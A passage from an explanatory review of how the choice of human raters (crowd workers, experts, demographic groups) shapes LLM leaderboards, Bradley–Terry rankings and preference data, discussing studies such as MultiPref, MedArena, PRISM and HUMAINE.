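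*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses this as a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's votes but is missing from the data used to fit the scores. The clearest example is the rater's identity. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' votes. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This greatly harms the few students who need the grant, and the data don't include income, which would explain why the votes disagreed.

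Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when every pair of options meets equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank the options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a voter prefers it to another option. On a leaderboard, this is a model's average win rate against all the other models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so options with more actual wins have higher scores.

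*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. If each person compares every pair once, the wins are as follows.

| | Against red | Against blue | Against green | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
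| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Three of the five people rank blue first, and blue beats both other colours. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these 15 votes gives red the highest score, about 53 points ahead of blue. The model predicts that red will win 58% of its comparisons with blue, although red won 40% of them in the data.

There is a case for red winning, since everyone ranks it first or second, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda favours options with broad appeal over divisive ones, which supporters see as compromise and critics as blandness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues think that the majority's favourite should win. Both rules are defensible, but a developer who fits Bradley–Terry scores is using Borda's, usually without having considered the alternative.

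Adding a third option can also make a ranking more sensitive to who votes. Let q be the share of voters who put red first, and let everyone else rank the colours as the three blue supporters did. Between red and blue alone, red needs q above one half to win. With green included, red averages 1 + q wins per voter and blue averages 2(1 − q), so red leads once q passes one third. If 30% of users and 40% of the pool put red first, a majority of each group prefers blue to red, but the pool's scores put red on top, while the users' scores would put blue on top.

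Adding more colours like green would further reduce the share of voters red needs to beat blue. If there are k such colours, which everyone ranks below red and red's supporters rank above blue, red needs a share of only 1/(k + 2), or one voter in ten when k is eight. Real votes are much less regular, but Halpern and colleagues describe sensitivity to near-duplicates as a well-known weakness of Borda, and many leaderboards list several versions of the same model.

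The order can also depend on which pairs people compare, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows for groups whose preferences conflict. In the colour example, blue would have come first if nobody had compared it with green. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adds that when people's votes don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the pairs compared most often have more influence on an unadjusted fit. Statisticians can correct for this by giving more weight to votes on rarely compared pairs, but this doesn't change the mix of voters.

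The Borda result also requires each option to have its own score. Leaderboards meet this condition, but reward models don't because they calculate every answer's score from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple reward model can score one answer below another even when every rater preferred the first.

Raters can disagree without distorting the order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people's tastes vary around the average independently and in the same way for every option, the fitted order matches the order of average benefit. This guarantee no longer holds when one model divides people and another leaves them all mildly satisfied. Even when it holds, the average covers only the raters, so a skewed pool can still give the wrong order for the users.

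Groups of Arena voters appear to disagree about which models are better. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 comparisons of 52 models and found that rankings fitted to a single language or language family separated the models far more sharply than rankings fitted to random groups of votes. Grok-4, one of the top five overall, came last among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. They also found that most decisive votes were cancelled by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. That is weak evidence on its own, because at a win rate of 57% about 86 of every 100 votes cancel out even if all voters have identical tastes.

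Some of the language groups had as few as 50 votes, which is too few to rank 52 models reliably. A model may also write worse Arabic than English, so the rankings could differ between languages even if the voters had the same tastes. Because the data do not identify the voters, Moondra and colleagues could not separate differences in taste from differences in the quality of the answers. To do that, researchers have to show the same answers to different kinds of people.

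## Experts and crowds judging the same answers

The example with technical and non-technical raters assumed that the two groups' win rates for one model differ by 15 percentage points. Researchers have measured such gaps by showing the same answers to people with and without training in a subject. The gaps range from almost nothing to about 30 points, depending heavily on what the raters are judging.

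### An early check on Arena's voters

In 2024, LMSYS had Berkeley graduate students re-judge some of the comparisons the crowd had voted on. These matched GPT-4 Turbo against either GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama-2-13b, a small open model. The crowd's votes agreed with an individual student's choices 73% to 83% of the time, which LMSYS took as evidence that the votes were of decent quality.

These agreement rates look high partly because GPT-4 Turbo was much better than its opponents. Against Llama-2-13b, the crowd preferred it 81% of the time and one of the students 89%. Two raters with those preference rates would agree on about 75% of comparisons even if their choices on individual prompts were unrelated, because both would usually pick GPT-4 Turbo. The crowd and this student actually agreed on 72.8%. The two students agreed with each other 89.8% of the time, compared with about 79% expected by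 chance, so they probably noticed things in the answers that the crowd missed. (Ties make these chance figures approximate.) Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, one student agreed with the crowd more often (83.1%) than with the other student (79.4%).

For a ranking, the win rates matter more than the agreement on single votes.

| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate | Crowd | One student | The other student |
|---|---|---|---|
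| Against Llama-2-13b | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| Against GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The crowd and both students preferred GPT-4 Turbo, but its win rate was about 6 to 13 percentage points lower with the crowd than with either student. Careless voting or a difference in taste could explain the gap. People who click at random pick each model half the time, which pulls a win rate towards 50% but can't push it past. If the students' average was right, random clicks in about a fifth of the votes comparing GPT-4 Turbo with Llama-2-13b, and a quarter of those comparing it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, would produce the crowd's numbers.

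### Different votes, identical rankings

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared experts with crowd workers on a much larger scale, using two existing datasets. One of them, MultiPref, which Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, has 10,461 comparisons of answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two experts who had passed a screening judged each comparison on a five-point scale.

Each pool had only two votes, so when they split, the pool's verdict depends on the rule for resolving the split. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these. In most of those cases, one pool had rated the answers as tied. On 9.2% of the 2,885 comparisons, or about 265, both experts preferred one answer and both crowd workers preferred the other.

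The other dataset comes from MT-Bench, whose six-model ranking Huang and colleagues had found comparatively stable. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected its votes for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They counted these voters as experts because the voters were more skilled than average crowd workers. Some of the benchmark's authors also voted. Jha compared the authors with the recruited experts on 246 cases where each group was unanimous. The two groups gave different verdicts on 30.5% of these cases and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

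In both datasets, the two pools nonetheless ranked the six models in the same order. This is possible because reversals in a model's favour offset reversals against it. For example, if a model takes part in 1,000 comparisons and a change of raters reverses 92 of them, 50 in its favour and 42 against it, its win rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points. In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowd workers changed the six win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, while neighbouring models in the ranking were 4 points apart on average.

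Jha suspects that the reversals affect reward models more than rankings, because reward models learn from individual votes, but did not test this. However, training also averages over many similar votes, so some of the reversals should cancel out, as they do in rankings.

### How much of the disagreement is chance

People in the same pool also disagree with each other. Miranda and colleagues assumed that raters within a group would not vary, but the two experts who judged each MultiPref comparison gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. Using different experts would therefore have changed many verdicts too.

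Separating the effect of the rater pool from chance requires three rates: how often two experts disagree, how often two crowd workers disagree, and how often an expert disagrees with a crowd worker. All three will be equal if the pools have the same tastes, but the expert-crowd rate will be higher than the average of the other two if their tastes differ. Jha reports only the rate for two experts.

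An invented example shows roughly how much of the disagreement between the pools chance could produce. Suppose everyone agrees on a quarter of the comparisons, and on the rest each person is equally likely to say A, B or tie. Any two people then disagree half the time, as MultiPref's experts did. If two pairs of people are drawn from a single pool, both pairs will be unanimous on a third of the comparisons. The pairs will give different verdicts on 17% of those, including 6% where they choose opposite winners. Jha's figures were 23.6% and 9.2%. Real raters don't follow such a simple pattern, and another mixture would give other numbers, but more than half of the disagreement between the pools could have arisen without any difference in taste.

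The MT-Bench result supports the same conclusion. The benchmark's authors and the recruited experts both came largely from universities, yet the two groups preferred opposite answers almost as often as MultiPref's experts and crowd workers did.

Win rates offer better evidence that the pools differ. Each model appears in about 3,500 MultiPref comparisons. With the tie-breaking rule that Jha used for the ranking, the pools chose opposite winners in 29.8% of all comparisons, and in another 15.1% one pool chose a winner while the other called a tie. A reversal changes a model's credit for the comparison by 1, and a change to or from a tie by a half. If these changes helped and hurt each model at random, its win rate would typically move by

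√((0.298 × 1² + 0.151 × 0.5²) / 3,500) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1 percentage point. The actual moves had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. So the crowd workers and the experts probably did favour slightly different models, though the gap is far smaller than the 15 points in the example of technical and non-technical raters. Six models make this a rough test, and a few prolific raters with unusual tastes could produce the same result.

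### Longer leaderboards

One pair of neighbours in the MultiPref ranking was only 0.8 points apart, and Jha thinks it was partly luck that they kept their places. For two neighbours g percentage points apart, Jha's estimate of the chance that a change of pool swaps them is

P(Z > g/2.6)

where Z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 2.6 is the standard deviation of the difference between two models' moves. A gap of 0.8 points gives a 38% chance of a swap, and a gap of 4.3 points gives 5%. Jha then imagined longer leaderboards, with the models evenly spaced over the same range of win rates as the original six, and calculated the chance that a change of pool displaces at least one model. The bottom row of this table applies the same formula to the 1-point moves that chance alone would cause.

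| | 6 models | 10 models | 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between neighbours | 4.0 points | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Chance of a displacement when experts replace crowd workers (Jha) | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.9997 |
| Chance of a displacement between two groups with the same tastes (estimated from Jha's figures) | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.99 |

With six models, nearly all of the risk of a displacement comes from the difference between the pools. With 20, even two groups with identical tastes would almost certainly rank some pair of neighbouring models differently by chance, so a displacement would be weak evidence about who the raters were. More votes would reduce the effect of chance but not the difference between the pools.

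Jha notes that the estimates assume even spacing, and that real leaderboards bunch their models together, which makes swaps more likely. In MultiPref, for example, the gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, and with those the formula gives a chance of about 60% instead of 28%. Jha trusts the estimates for longer leaderboards because resampling the real comparisons also displaced a model 28% of the time. That match is probably a coincidence, because the formula's 28% is for six evenly spaced models and the real ones are uneven. Jha also puts one pair's chance of swapping at 38%, and a whole ranking can't be less likely to change than a single pair within it.

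Keeping the range of win rates fixed exaggerates the risk, because leaderboards with more models usually cover a wider range of quality. Twenty models with gaps of 4 points would have about a 0.7 chance of a displacement. A displacement can also be as minor as two models swapping 14th and 15th place. The figures support Jha's warning that a stable ranking of six models doesn't show that a ranking of 50 would be stable, but the exact probabilities deserve little weight.

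### Which pool AI judges agree with

Many developers save time and money by using an AI model instead of people to compare answers. They usually check such a judge by counting how often it agrees with human votes, so the result depends on whose votes they use. Jha had three open models judge 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, showing each pair of answers in both orders. The table covers the comparisons on which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

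| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. When Jha included every comparison, the gap shrank to between 2 and 4 points, and for two of the judges it could have been due to chance. Other details mattered more than the pool of raters. Swapping the order of the answers reversed a judge's preference in 24% to 45% of comparisons, and one judge gave the same verdict only 47% of the time when its output format changed.

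The cause of the lean is unknown. Jha first attributed it to noise in the votes, but withdrew that explanation because the most consistent judges leaned least. Another possibility, which Jha has not tested, is that developers trained these models on votes from crowd workers.

Other AI judges have agreed more with experts than with crowds. In the 2024 Arena check, GPT-4 agreed with the crowd 75.6% of the time in both match-ups and with the students 76% to 81% of the time. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) describes conversations where AI models and experts gave similar ratings and crowd workers did not. In 48% of the conversations where the typical expert found a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker found it validating or understanding. No two experts ever disagreed in that way. A single dissenting crowd worker is easy to find if several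 people rated each conversation. Still, training should help raters notice when a warm-sounding reply is dismissive.

Agreement with experts can also be low in absolute terms. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers to 25 questions in each field. AI judges matched the dietitians' overall preference 68% of the time and the psychologists' 64%, compared with 50% by chance.

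An AI judge may also reward different features from the people it replaces. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 votes by 102 researchers on answers to scientific questions, and had four AI models judge the same answers. The researchers preferred answers with more varied sources but fewer citations in total, and showed no clear preference for length. The AI judges favoured varied sources even more, and Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers. The researchers could open the cited papers and the AI judges could not, which may explain part of the difference.

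### Medicine

Patients can't easily check a drug dose or a diagnosis, so expert knowledge should matter a great deal in medicine, but there is little direct evidence. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to questions written as a patient might ask them. The physicians scored qualities including medical accuracy, completeness and possible harm, while the laypeople's ratings covered trust and ease of understanding. The ChatGPT answers that physicians scored as more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand. With Gemini, laypeople tended to trust the answers that physicians found more accurate. Lay raters might therefore pick the worse ChatGPT answer if they vote for clarity, but the better Gemini answer if they vote for trustworthiness. The laypeople were about 25 years old on average and nearly all lived in Europe,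 and 15 raters are too few to establish how common either pattern is.

*Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages* suggests that patients without medical training notice some weaknesses in answers and do not simply reward fluency. A panel of patients rated the trustworthiness of replies by physicians and by a chatbot to messages from people with cancer. When the message asked for general information, the panel found the two about equally trustworthy, with 22% of ratings for each falling in the two lowest categories. For messages about medical decisions, 49% of the chatbot's ratings fell in those categories, compared with 7% of the physicians'.

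Different kinds of raters also tend to agree about warmth. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review that pools earlier studies, found that AI replies generally matched or beat physicians' replies for empathy, whether the raters were patients, clinicians or third parties. The average advantage was large, at about one standard deviation. The groups mostly rated different replies in different studies, which is weaker evidence of agreement than ratings of the same replies would be, but the results still make it unlikely that only laypeople find chatbots kind.

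The largest collection of clinicians' votes comes from MedArena, a site like Arena that admits only clinicians and checks the licences of those in the United States. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians on 12 models. Most of the clinicians were doctors, and 62% had at least five years of licensed experience. They asked their own questions, about a third of them on medical facts and another third on treatment. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking ranked first, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

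Clinicians explained 153 of their votes, most often by saying that the preferred answer had more depth and detail. They gave that reason about a third of the time and accuracy only about a fifth of the time. They may still have cared about accuracy, because a clinician comparing two correct answers has to choose on other grounds. One pathologist, asking about an image, recognised a tangle typical of Alzheimer's disease and rejected the answer describing a nonexistent balloon-shaped structure, a mistake few lay raters would have caught.

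Clinicians also evidently liked neatly formatted answers, as bold text and lists had statistically significant effects on their votes. The answers they preferred were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804, but length had no clear effect once Wu and colleagues controlled for the other features. Style control, which adjusts scores for features like these, moved Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from first to third and Gemini 2.5 Pro to first, although the adjusted and unadjusted scores were very similar overall.

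Wu and colleagues contrast their experts with Chatbot Arena's lay users, but they did not show any laypeople the answers the clinicians judged. The two sites also use different prompts and models, so a difference between their rankings would not isolate the effect of expertise. Each of the 12 models in Wu and colleagues' study took part in only about 260 comparisons, so its win rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

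### Fiction

The clearest conflict between trained and untrained raters comes from creative writing. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. The writers and several AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. The same writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair, and no writer judged their own work.

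Some of the AI passages came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers prompted with instructions and 20 sample excerpts. Others came from versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned, or trained further, on one author's complete works. The paper gives its results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. In a choice between two passages, this ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, so it makes preferences look more lopsided than they are. The trained writers' ratio of 0.13 for the prompted models' writing quality means an AI win rate of about 27%. The table converts all the ratios to win rates.

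| AI win rate against human writers | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted AI, likeness to the author | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned AI, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned AI, likeness to the author | 74% | 80% |

The two groups preferred opposite sides when judging the quality of the prompted models' writing, and they were 30 percentage points apart. A pool would have tied if about a quarter of its raters were trained writers. After fine-tuning, the gap fell to 12 points and both groups preferred the AI passages, so any mixture of the two would choose the same winner.

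The trained writers also agreed with one another more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement about the quality of the prompted passages was 0.41 among the trained writers and 0.08 among the general readers. One general reader's vote is therefore a very poor predictor of the next reader's. But the general readers preferred the prompted AI too often for chance to explain, since random clicking would have put the AI's win rate among them at 50%. In a blind New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers also preferred the AI text.

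The trained writers were reacting to signs of AI writing. The more strongly an AI detector rated a prompted passage as machine-written, the less often they chose it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. The general readers did not mark such passages down. The detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, which fits the trained writers' shift in preference. Recognising a cliché takes knowledge gained from wide reading, but disliking it is a matter of taste, and readers who have never met the phrase lose nothing by enjoying it. The trained writers may also have favoured passages by people with the same schooling as theirs, since their fellow participants had written all of the human ones.

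Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for similar patterns in the ratings that 101 people gave 1,471 stories in five earlier datasets. They measured 17 features of each story and estimated which mattered to each reader. Readers fell into two clusters. One, mostly laypeople, put weight on readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about how themes and emotions developed. However, unlike in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, critics and lay readers had read different stories, which may explain some of the contrast.

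### Code and other matters of taste

An expert's vote combines knowledge with preferences that other experts may not share. While collecting the MT-Bench votes, Zheng and colleagues showed raters GPT-4's judgement when it differed from their own. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their choice in only 34%. So in at least 41% of cases they accepted GPT-4's choice as reasonable but kept their own, which suggests a difference in taste more than a mistake. Some of those willing to change may have spotted an error, and others may have deferred to GPT-4.

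*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found similar disagreement among board-certified psychiatrists, who could not reliably agree on whether AI answers were therapeutically appropriate. The paper attributes this to different clinical philosophies, which averaging their scores would hide. A developer who hired three psychiatrists would get their views on how a therapist ought to talk as well as their knowledge of suicide risk and drug interactions.

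Preference is easier to separate from correctness in programming, because people can compare two programs that both work. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,944 pairs of short Python programs that solve the same problem. The programs in each pair differ in number of comments, division into functions, efficiency or readability. People wrote many of the programs, and an AI model rewrote others to create the contrast. The researchers recruited 73 raters with computer science degrees and software engineering experience. To qualify, each had to get all eight test pairs right, for instance by spotting which program had more comments. Three raters judged each pair on a six-point scale from a strong preference for one program to a strong preference for the other.

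Two experts judging the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 if they had picked their answers at random. The average difference was 1.93 on comments, almost the same as random, and even on readability it was 1.49. These raters could all see what distinguished the programs, but they agreed little about which was better.

Even judgments of efficiency left room for preference. Mokhova and colleagues examined 20 pairs where GPT-5 disagreed with at least one expert. GPT-5 sometimes favoured the program that was faster on typical inputs, while experts might care more about the worst case. Either choice can be right, depending on where the program will run. GPT-5's ratings as a whole were spread much like the experts', but it often differed from them on particular pairs. Comparing only the overall spread would have hidden these differences and made GPT-5 look like a good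 substitute for the experts.

Mokhova and colleagues had no lay raters, so their experiment can't show whether programmers' preferences differ from other people's. It does show that recruiting programmers as raters doesn't settle how an AI model should write code. A developer who trains a model on votes like these will get one that writes an average amount of comments, which many programmers dislike.

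## What recruited samples of the public show

Raters can differ from the public in demographics as well as expertise. Arena's voters may be younger or more American than the public, but outsiders can't check because the site doesn't publish who they are. Some researchers have therefore recruited raters by demographic group and compared how each group ranks the models.

### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recruited in late 2023 through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online studies. The US and UK samples, of 300 people each, matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and 33 smaller national studies covered the rest of the world. Everyone had to speak English, and the full sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

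Each participant held about six conversations: two unguided ones on any subject, two on their values and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message in 50 words or fewer, and the participant rated every answer on a slider. The researchers converted these ratings into comparisons and ranked the models, first for everyone and then by region and type of conversation. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, rose seven in Africa. Rankings also varied by type of conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial topics but not in unguided conversations, and Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse.

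Some of a seven-place move is probably due to chance, because these are the most striking of many possible moves and the groups were small. Outside the two census samples, PRISM had about 900 participants for the rest of the world, so the African and Asian rankings are each based on a few hundred people at most. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people were too noisy to separate the top ten models clearly.

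PRISM also applied its ranking method to Chatbot Arena's votes. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena, and Zephyr 7B did significantly better. The difference could reflect a bias among Arena's voters, but PRISM's participants were also paid, and they discussed abortion and religion more than code. They gave lower ratings to answers that refused to engage and, to a lesser extent, to answers with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions," both of which are rare when someone asks for help with Python.

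PRISM tested the effect of unrepresentative raters most directly by simulating small panels drawn from its US sample. Each panel picked the model it rated highest on average, and that choice was then judged by how the rest of the sample had rated the model. Smaller panels more often picked a model that other people liked less. Panels of 100 men served the whole sample worse than representative panels of 100 people. Panels of 100 white people appeared to serve the whole sample better on average than representative panels did, but they left non-white participants worse off.

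No panel of raters could have picked a model that everyone preferred. Even the most popular model in the US sample got the top rating in only 45% of the conversations where it appeared, usually against three other models.

### HUMAINE

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is a newer study with many more raters, designed to compare groups. Its leaderboard, HUMAINE, is based on 23,404 paid Prolific participants in the US and the UK. The researchers recruited for 22 groups: six by age (18–34, 35–54 and 55 or over in each country), eight by ethnicity and eight by politics, from Democrats to supporters of Reform UK. One person could belong to several groups.

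Participants chose their own topic and talked to two unnamed models side by side. Each message went to both models, so neither conversation could move to an easier subject. After at least three turns, and typically six, participants said which model was better overall or called a tie. They also compared the models on reasoning, communication style, fluidity, and trust and safety. An AI model checked for one-word messages and other signs of low effort, and the researchers removed the participants who received three warnings, who made up less than 1.6% of the sample.

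Petrova and colleagues then fitted an extended Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties and for differences between groups. Each AI model has a baseline score θ, plus an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. If u is the sum of a model's adjustments for a particular rater, the advantage of model A over model B for that rater is

η = θ(A) − θ(B) + [u(A) − u(B)]/√3

and the chances of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are in the proportions e^η : ν : e^−η, where ν measures how readily people call ties. Suppose that A's baseline score is 0.1 higher than B's, so that A wins 55% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. If A's adjustment for people over 55 is 0.3 lower than B's, and nothing else differs, η falls to −0.07 and A wins only 46% of those people's decisive votes.

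The fit also estimates how much the adjustments vary by age, ethnicity and politics. Where there is no consistent pattern, it shrinks them towards zero, so a few odd votes in a small group don't produce a large adjustment. The researchers then weighted the groups to match the census.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall among the 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best, but rankings varied between groups of voters. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from Mistral, was first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it was second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first among older people in both countries.

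Older people also called ties slightly more often, in 12.5% of overall judgements compared with 9.7% for the youngest group. The tie rate depended far more on what people were asked to judge than on their age. On trust and safety, 65% of judgements were ties, perhaps because conversations about topics like sport or cooking rarely test a model's ethics.

### How reliable the group rankings are

HUMAINE is large, but each of its strata has only 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons. Its 28 models make 378 pairs, so each stratum averages about five to seven votes per pair. The votes are spread unevenly because the software chose pairs whose outcome was hardest to predict. This method ranks models of similar quality efficiently, but it doesn't make up for a small sample.

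By a rough calculation, chance alone would misplace a typical model by about two places in a ranking by raw win rates. Each model took part in about 130 to 190 comparisons per stratum, so its win rate has a margin of error of 7 or 8 percentage points. The calculation assumes that the models' true win rates are spread evenly from 30% to 70%, which puts adjacent models 1.5 points apart. The shrinkage in Petrova and colleagues' method should reduce the effect of chance, but the average shift of 2.8 places surely includes some of it.

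The strata for age, ethnicity and politics are of similar size, so chance should disturb all three sets of rankings about equally. Yet models moved roughly twice as far in the rankings by age as in the other two, which suggests that at least part of the age difference is real. The comparison is imperfect because the method shrinks the age adjustments less and so lets more noise through.

Magistral Medium's fall also needs careful interpretation. Its overall score was very close to those of xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, so a small drop could move it down several places. The researchers also singled it out because its ranks varied so much. But it fell in both countries, with different people voting in each, so chance is a less likely explanation for the direction of the change, though not for its exact size.

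The groups' votes also overlap. HUMAINE has 119,890 judgements, or about 24,000 comparisons with five judgements each, but 22 separate strata of at least 1,848 comparisons would need more than 40,000. Many comparisons must therefore count towards two or three strata, which makes it harder to separate the effect of age from that of politics. The statistical model assumes that these effects are additive. Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption on tie rates. Departures from it accounted for only 7% of the variation between groups for age and politics in the US, but 50% for politics and ethnicity in the UK. Some of the UK groups were tiny (Black supporters of Reform UK provided only 26 observations), so chance probably inflated the 50% figure. Tie rates also don't show which models the groups preferred.

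Other researchers who used HUMAINE's data had the same shortage of votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a later release with 33 models and 174,000 votes, but keeps only 15 models so that each group has enough connected comparisons. Even then, the smallest ethnic group had 1,392 votes, or about 13 per pair of models.

Even many more votes wouldn't show why the age groups differ, because people chose their own topics. In PRISM, for instance, older people talked more about elections and travel. Magistral Medium may have been weaker on the subjects that older people raised. That difference would still matter to someone choosing a chatbot for older people, but reweighting votes by age on a fixed set of prompts wouldn't reproduce it.

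All three of HUMAINE's authors work for Prolific, which sells access to participants like these and gains if developers distrust open voting sites. The paper warns that tuning models on "narrow, tech-savvy feedback" could exclude much of the public. But the study didn't stratify participants by technical experience, so it never compared tech-savvy raters with anyone else. It didn't stratify by gender or education either. Prolific's announcement of the first results, *HUMAINE*, is more restrained about the groups the study did compare, describing the differences between them as "not large enough to fundamentally alter the top-level rankings".

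### When the answers are too much alike

Groups can also appear to agree because the answers they compared did not differ on the point that divides them. Suppose two people tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, and only one of them would like an answer that speaks of faith. If both answers on offer are secular, the two people may well vote the same way.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows why. Let each answer's score for a rater be q + w·r, where q is the answer's general quality, r is how religious it is, and w is how much this rater likes religious answers. The vote depends on the difference between the scores,

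q(A) − q(B) + w·[r(A) − r(B)]

and if the two answers are equally religious, the second part is zero. The votes then contain no information about w, however many people vote and however carefully the researchers recruited them.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with real models. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, with four answers to choose from for each. The researchers hand-picked three of the answers to represent two opposing values and a balance between them, and the fourth was a Llama model's ordinary answer. Most of the requests involved one of two contrasts that political scientists use to compare cultures, either secular versus traditional values or self-expression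 versus an emphasis on economic and physical security.

In every country, people's choices spread across all four combinations of these values. When 21 AI models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers fell in the secular, self-expressive combination, where only 41% of the people were. A set of four answers sampled from one model in the usual way included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Some of the variety among the people must be chance, since each person's position on a contrast rests on about seven choices and someone clicking at random would often land to one side of the middle, but random clicks can't explain why the models were so uniform.

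Zhang and colleagues propose asking one model for four answers at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. They then trained models to favour each value in turn, using PRISM's prompts and an AI judge in place of human raters. Models trained on ordinary answers, including PRISM's originals from 21 different models, beat the untrained ones hardly more often than chance. Those trained on the varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. Asking one model for different kinds of answer therefore works much better than adding more models to a comparison.

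Meta, where most of these researchers work, used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers. The raters came from a data-labelling company rather than YouGov's nationally representative samples, though a subset of 2,215 raters is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

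Community Alignment doesn't compare how different groups rank the models, so it can't confirm or refute HUMAINE's results. It does suggest that groups differ more in what they want than in how they rank the available models. This is partly reassuring for leaderboards, because a preference that none of the answers satisfies can't bias their ranking. It is more worrying for developers training models. If raters never see a traditional answer, their votes can't show that many users would have preferred one, even if the rater pool perfectly matches the users.

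### Demographic traits predict individual judgements poorly

Several studies have found that knowing a rater's demographic traits barely helps to predict their judgements, which suggests that traits such as age and ethnicity don't strongly shape what people like.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained a Llama model to predict how a particular person rated a particular text. Along with the text, some versions of the model received the person's age, gender, race and education, and others received only an arbitrary ID number for the person.

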